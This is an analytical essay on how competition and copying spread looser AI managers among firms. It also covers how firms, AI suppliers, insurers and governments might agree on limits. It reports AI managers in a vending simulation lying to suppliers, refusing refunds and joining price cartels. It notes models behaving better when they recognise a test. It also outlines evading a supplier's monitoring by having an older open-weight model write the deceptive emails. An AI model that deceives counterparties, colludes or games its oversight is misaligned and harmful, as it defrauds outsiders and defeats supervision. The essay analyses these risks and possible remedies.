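Even a large productivity lead does not reliably make a firm grow faster. In 2010 Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found only weak links between French and Italian manufacturers' productivity or profits and their growth. *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, a 2015 paper by Dosi and other co-authors, covered France, Germany, Britain and the United States. It found that productivity accounted for about 15% to 20% of the variation in firms' growth, and that changes in a firm's relative productivity mattered more than its level. Industries became more productive mainly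 because individual firms improved, rather than because better firms gained market share. In the Price equation, this means a large second term and a small first one.

A 2-point difference in yearly growth between loose and restrained firms would explain far less of the variation in growth than productivity does. Suppose half of the firms are loose, and growth rates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. Management style would then account for about 0.25% of the variation. For it to account for 15%, the difference would have to be nearly 17 points.

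American firms have also come to grow less in response to a productivity advantage. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues showed in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020) that productivity gaps between businesses had widened since the 1980s, but that more productive businesses expanded their workforces less strongly than before. Their result is a poor guide to AI-run firms, because they measured growth in jobs and AI-run firms can expand without hiring many people.

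Theoretical work also suggests that selection can be slow or misdirected. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison, based on evidence from real industries, in which competition took a very long time to settle and stronger strategies often failed to displace weaker ones that had started earlier. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck carries over from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the model's top performers are increasingly likely to be lucky rather than skilled, so selection can work against the most skilled firms.

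### How fast copying can go

Suppose a fifth of the remaining restrained firms adopt the loose style each year and none switch back. Even if the two kinds of firm grow equally fast, restrained firms' share after *t* years is 90% × 0.8<sup>*t*</sup>, which falls to 50% in about 2.6 years.

| Years | Loose share from a 2-point growth lead alone | Loose share from copying alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
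| 1 | 10.2% | 28% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 71% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 90% |

The copying rate is invented, and the fast result requires owners to know about the loose style and be willing to adopt it from the start. If each restrained owner instead looks at one randomly chosen rival a year and has a 20% chance of copying a loose one, the shift takes between 11 and 12 years, because most rivals are restrained at first.

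Copying can also go both ways. If 20% of restrained firms become loose each year but 30% of loose ones become restrained, perhaps after a lawsuit or a bad experience, the share of loose firms settles at 40% and never reaches half the market.

Owners can spread the better-earning style only if they can tell which one earns more. With a 2-point growth difference and the same 20-point standard deviation, a loose firm outgrows a restrained one in only about 53% of yearly comparisons, so an owner who copies whichever of two firms grew faster does little better than chance. An owner would need the accounts of nearly 1,600 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single year.

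Suppose every owner compares her firm with one random rival each year and adopts the rival's style if the rival grew faster. Many switch from restrained to loose, but nearly as many switch the other way, so the share of loose firms takes about 39 years to rise from 10% to 50%. That is much less time than growth alone would take, but still far longer than three years. With a growth difference of 10 points, the rise would take about eight years.

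If the growth difference is small, a three-year shift to the loose style would therefore require owners to adopt it for some other reason, such as a convincing sales pitch or a famous success. Alchian argued that firms facing uncertainty copy whatever successful firms have in common, and that standard price mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets began this way. But a style that spread regardless of what it earned would be a fashion, and better evidence about results could stop it.

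### What AI changes

The essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that competition will select among fully automated firms at unprecedented speed, because AI workers and managers can be copied, merged and scaled up. The essay is about future AIs that can do almost anything a person can, but the AI managers of 2026 are already easier to copy than human managers.

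AI managers can be copied exactly, which removes one of the main reasons that differences between human-run firms last. A well-run factory depends on habits that its own managers may be unable to describe, so a competitor that visits and copies the layout may gain very little. An AI manager's instructions are a text file, so an owner who obtains a rival's file and rents the same model has much of the rival's management the same day. She still lacks the rival's supplier contracts, sales records and reputation, and she may not be able to get the file, since firms have a strong reason to keep profitable instructions secret.

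Copying a whole file or model also spreads traits that contributed nothing to its success. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* compares this to biology, where a harmful characteristic can "hitchhike" on a useful one. Harmless characteristics can do the same. An owner who chose the honest GPT-6 Astra because it led Andon Labs' vending rankings in September 2026 would have helped spread honesty whether or not she cared about it. If the next top-ranked model lies, owners who choose it for its ranking will help spread lying.

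Exact copying also leaves less room for accidental innovation. Alchian thought some innovations came from firms that tried to copy a successful rival and made mistakes that happened to work. An exact copy of an instruction file contains no such mistakes, so new styles have to come from people or AI managers that change the instructions on purpose. Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection works differently depending on how faithfully traits are copied and how much a small change alters an individual's success. AI managers can be copied exactly, and a small edit to their instructions, such as changing "make a profit" to "grow as fast as possible", could have a large effect.

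When entry is cheap, a style can also spread through new firms, which can start with the latest AI manager without changing an old one. If new filter sellers took 10% of the market each year and all of them were loose, the loose share would go from 10% to 50% in less than six years, even if no existing firm changed its style. But most new firms start small, and if they took only 2% a year, the same shift would take 29 years. Some new firms will also be restrained, which slows the shift further and may keep the loose share below half.

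Faster decisions speed up selection only where slow decisions limit firms' growth. If an AI manager reinvests its profits every three months instead of once a year, and each round of reinvestment gives less constrained firms a 2-point lead, the yearly lead rises to about 8 points and the shift takes 27 years instead of 110. But a filter seller can't earn profits that quickly if its stock takes two months to arrive by ship and its customers replace their filters twice a year. An online software business has fewer such delays, so growth could matter much more there.

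An advantage spreads more slowly when firms rent the same AI model. The growth term in the Price equation depends on how much firms differ, so if every filter seller's manager has the same built-in rule against lying, no firm can gain market share by having a looser one. Firms would still differ in their instructions and spending limits. If built-in restrictions accounted for half of a 2-point difference in growth, the difference would be only 1 point in a market where every firm used the same model, and loose firms would take 220 years to go from 10% to 50% through growth alone.

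An update to a shared model can also change all the firms that use it at once. If firms with 40% of the market rented the same model and an update removed its rule against bluffing suppliers, up to 40% of the market could become less constrained without any firm outgrowing another. This change would appear entirely in the second term of the equation. It would count as market selection only if the developer made it because customers were moving to less constrained models that earned more.

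Among ordinary AI-run firms, an advantage is therefore likely to spread mainly through copying, which includes switching models. It can take decades for an industry to change through some firms failing and others growing faster, while owners can change their managers' settings in minutes. The main exceptions are markets where restrictions or caution reduce a firm's growth by tens of percentage points a year, because a restrained firm there may fail before its owner decides to loosen its manager's settings.

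Copying can also spread a style before penalties arrive. Suppose the loose filter sellers grow 16% a year until they are exposed, the restrained ones grow 10%, and the first penalties arrive after four years. Growth alone would raise the loose share from 10% to only 12% by then. Copying alone would raise it to about 63% if a fifth of restrained firms adopted the loose style each year, even if penalties later made it a losing style. Owners could then switch back just as quickly if they still had the money to pay the penalties and people who knew how to supervise a manager.

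## Can firms, AI suppliers and governments agree on limits?

An owner who tightens her AI manager's rules may lose sales to rivals who leave theirs loose. If all the owners tighten their rules, none loses sales to the others by doing so, and all may earn more. In the trust game, for instance, each firm earns 4 once firms with loose rules are common, but would earn 10 if no manager could invent faults.

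A firm may therefore welcome a limit on the whole industry that it would refuse to adopt alone. The table shows invented figures for one filter seller's yearly profit, in tens of thousands of dollars, after it has agreed on a limit with a rival.

| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the agreement | 3 | 0 |
| Firm breaks it | 5 | 1 |

Both firms earn more if both keep the agreement than if both break it. But each firm earns more by breaking it, whatever the other does, so if they deal only once, both break it and earn 1.

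### When an agreement holds

If the two sellers compete for years, each can threaten to drop the agreement for good once the other breaks it. Let *δ* be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to a firm today. Keeping the agreement earns 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good if

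*δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2*

So each firm has to value next year's profits at least half as much as this year's (*δ* ≥ 0.5). A 10% discount rate gives a secure business a *δ* of 0.91, which easily meets this condition. A firm with an even chance of closing within the year has a *δ* of only about 0.45, so it will cheat.

Hidden violations and new entrants make the condition harder to meet. Let *q* be the chance that the rival discovers a violation in the year it happens. Let *h* be the chance each year that a newcomer who never signed wrecks the agreement, leaving both firms with 1 a year. The condition becomes

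*δ × (1 − h) × (1 + q) ≥ 1*

| Chance of discovery (*q*) | Chance that a newcomer wrecks it (*h*) | Lowest *δ* that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 20% | None |

In the last row, even a firm that cares as much about next year as about this one will cheat. Lies to suppliers probably belong near the bottom of the table, because a filter seller can't read her rival's emails and anyone can open a shop with a rented AI manager. Prices belong near the top because everyone can see them, so firms may find it easier to keep an agreement to fix prices than an agreement not to lie to suppliers.

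*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies the same threat to two AI developers. If either develops AI faster than safety research can keep up, it exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, restraint is stable but constant racing is not. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, and a developer gains nothing by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that briefly slows while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout.

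Secrecy makes restraint harder in their model too. If a developer can hide its progress until release, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may then last only if the rival can respond soon enough.

### The Chicago model of AI developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects safety. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety work, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hit every firm, whichever one caused it.

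As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer any catastrophe.

Common rules help most in this situation, because firms no longer have to match their rivals' speed. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a single firm can also help if it credibly commits to going slower, since its competitors should then slow down too.

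Limits on resources, such as computing power, are less reliable. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to benefit from AGI, and more resources let them do more safety work while they race. A cap on computing power could then increase the risk by reducing safety work. Above the critical number, more resources raise the risk, so a cap can reduce it. A government would have to know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical number, and that depends on how dangerous AGI is, which experts dispute. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

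Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one firm going first. In his model, when one developer restrains itself, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. In his main example, three racing developers pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months. A common rule would lengthen that to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% comes from a scenario, not from data, so the comparison between racing and a common rule is more useful than either number.

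Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI. Gan predicts it won't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from speeding up. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord's commitments as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

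### What carries over to AI-run firms

Filter sellers differ from AI developers in two ways. They win no enormous prize for being first, except in markets with strong network effects, and one seller's misconduct doesn't usually ruin the others. So if the restrained seller publicly commits to honest bargaining, her rivals have little reason to follow and may take her customers instead. The Chicago result about one firm's commitment mostly doesn't apply to filter sellers, because it depends on a shared danger.

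Firms that rent the same AI model share its reputation, so a firm whose AI manager is caught lying bears only a small part of the damage, and its competitors bear the rest.

The argument for common rules applies better here. An industry-wide rule protects honest sellers from being undercut, whether or not anyone fears a catastrophe. Such a rule matters most where misconduct is profitable even after penalties, as it often is when the victims are outsiders. Firms need no agreement where customers and suppliers already punish lying enough to make it unprofitable.

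*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market closer to the one for AI managers, in which one AI supplier serves several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, and both the firms and the supplier can spend money on prevention. Competition generally makes the firms spend more on prevention than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The supplier may spend too little because it can't charge for all the benefit. Minimum safety rules increase spending on prevention, but strict ones cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

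This result contradicts the idea that competition always weakens safeguards, but it covers only mistakes that cost the firm money. A successful lie to a wholesaler is profitable, so the same incentives would encourage it. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar and going first brings an advantage, but that some firms hold back to learn from rivals' experiments. An owner might likewise let a competitor try an AI manager first, though she would see the competitor's early sales long before any lawsuit.

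### Limits set by the AI supplier

Thousands of shop owners can't monitor one another, but many rent their AI managers from the same few suppliers. A supplier can train its model to refuse certain acts, forbid them in its terms of use, and close the accounts of firms that break those terms. If it monitors what its models write, it may notice that three sellers' managers have agreed on a price, which the sellers' customers couldn't see.

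Claude Opus 5 joined cartels in the vending simulation and Opus 5.5 refused to, so a firm that upgraded from one to the other might have stopped fixing prices without its owner deciding to. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, so an AI supplier's influence over its customers' conduct depends on how well it trains its models.

Monitoring also has drawbacks. A firm may not want its AI supplier reading its contracts, especially if the supplier also serves its competitors. A supplier that closes accounts loses revenue, while most of the benefit goes to others.

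#### Open-weight models

A firm that dislikes these limits can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The developer can't monitor how the firm uses the model or cut off access, and the firm can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are only months behind the best closed ones. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this pattern will continue, because training the best model is very expensive but matching it six months later is cheap.

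A six-month lag can still be expensive. The best balance in Andon Labs' vending simulation had been rising by about $822 a month, so a model six months behind might earn about $4,900 less over the simulated year. Refusing refunds was worth at most $424, so an owner who switched to the older model just to avoid paying refunds would lose more than ten times what she saved. This loss will shrink if the leading models become so good at running shops that further progress hardly matters.

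She could also use both models, with the leading one choosing the stock and setting the prices and an open-weight one writing the emails to wholesalers. Inventing a rival offer takes little skill, so an old model could do it, and the leading model's supplier would see only the honest parts of the business. Limits set by suppliers therefore work better against misconduct that requires the best model's skill and knowledge of the whole business than against simple lies.

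#### When suppliers retreat

Competition among AI suppliers can lead them to relax their own rules. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

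Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that no company could meet the toughest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, under which Anthropic will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise therefore lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost that lead, which is when delay would most harm its competitive position. By late May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

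The same policy also provides evidence that restraint can spread. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that it introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost. This history suggests that a supplier will keep limits that do little harm to its business and reconsider those that threaten its position. A supplier would probably keep a rule against inventing quotes, unless many customers discovered how much it costs them.

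A supplier's refusal also may not stop a customer. When Anthropic wouldn't let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the department cut its use of them, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Refusing also had some benefit for Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download chart over the following days.

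It is still unclear how long suppliers' shared limits last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence about whether these work in the long run.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

If competing suppliers agree on limits to avoid undercutting each other, they may break antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four firms (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that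 this makes subscriptions less valuable.

In a longer version of that report, Huamani (2026) adds that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Each company fears falling behind if it slows alone, so the lawsuit leaves companies only the option they say competition prevents. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

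The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Executives who publicly welcome the same essay may share an opinion without having promised each other anything, and a jury might or might not infer a promise. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, it may be illegal even if the executives meant well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

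Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. An exemption would let competitors discuss what they have learned about dangerous models without fear of a lawsuit. They could also use it to hide agreements to limit output and raise prices. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention warn it may mainly protect established firms and their profits.

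The danger of abuse depends on what the firms agree to do. Customers lose little or nothing if filter sellers agree that their managers won't invent quotes. But an agreement to cap advertising at 5% of sales would weaken competition for customers and might amount to a cartel. An antitrust waiver limited to honesty and the sharing of safety information would therefore be easier to defend than one that also covered how fast firms grow. This makes expansionism, which may be the most profitable trait, the hardest to restrain by agreement.

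Two routes avoid most of the problem. A government can impose the limit itself, as the EU does by requiring oversight for some uses of AI, or a supplier can set a rule for its own customers without consulting other suppliers. The second route is quicker, but the supplier still faces the competition that an agreement would have suspended.

### Insurers and standards

Insurers could enforce limits without an agreement between competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would then insist on minimum safeguards. They have no product to rush out, so they wouldn't have to choose between speed and safety as developers do.

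For an ordinary AI-run firm, compulsory liability insurance would also deal with owners who have little to lose. Suppose each filter seller must have $200,000 of insurance against harm its AI manager does to others. The insurer puts the yearly chance of a claim at 2% for a firm that logs its manager's messages and checks its contracts, and at 8% for one that does neither. The expected claims are $4,000 and $16,000 a year. If premiums reflect them, the careless firm pays $12,000 more each year, which would cut the growth of a seller that reinvests a $100,000 profit by about 1.2 percentage points. The owner pays every year instead of after a lawsuit four years later, and she can't avoid paying by keeping the firm's bank account empty.

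Insurers need to know the risk, though, and nobody has a long record of claims against AI managers. If insurers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, they charge both the same and give neither a reason to improve. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and fines, so an insurer may refuse to pay when an AI manager has lied. The victim would then go uncompensated, and the insurer would have less reason to check for lies. Where the law doesn't make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, the insurer faces no claims for that harm and has no financial reason to prevent it.

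A technical standard could give insurers something to check. It might require a program that compares every price the manager quotes with the offers it has received, a log that the owner can't alter, and human approval above a set amount. A wholesaler could ask for a certificate of compliance before shipping on credit. In the trust game, a loose firm earns less than an honest one if suppliers recognise it more than about 45% of the time, so even an imperfect certificate might be enough to remove the loose firm's advantage.

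The certificate would have to cover the manager the firm uses in practice, since an owner can change the instructions after the inspection. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Random checks of the live system would help with both problems. Standards also take time, as the delays to the EU's have shown, and they bind nobody until a law, an insurer or an important customer demands them. In the United States, a June 2026 draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* includes audits by independent verification organisations, but these are in its title on the most advanced AI, and a shop's AI manager would need a cheaper version.

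### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks (2023) proposes designing AI agents to care about people, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. His most ambitious institution is an AI version of Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a group of cooperating AIs strong enough to restrain any selfish one.

Hendrycks answers the breeding objection by saying that competitors can sell or use a more selfish version. That reply also counts against his proposal about motives, and against constraints unless everyone has to adopt them. Institutions therefore matter most to his argument, because they could make selfish conduct unprofitable instead of relying on firms to give up the profit.

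In a market, an AI Leviathan might be a network of monitoring agents that read firms' trading records, report lies and shut offenders out of future deals. It could raise the chance of detection at little cost. But monitors built on the same models as the managers may share their weaknesses, as Anthropic's lenient AI chief executive did. Firms that expect to be caught would stay outside the network unless the others refused to trade with them. Whoever controlled the monitors could also use them against honest competitors, so the network would need its own courts, auditors and human supervisors.

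Hendrycks and others have separately suggested that the United States and China might restrain each other's AI development by threatening to sabotage data centres. It would be a crime for a filter seller to attack a rival's computers, so these firms depend on an outside institution to punish cheating. That institution needs access to their records and the power to impose a loss larger than the gain from cheating.
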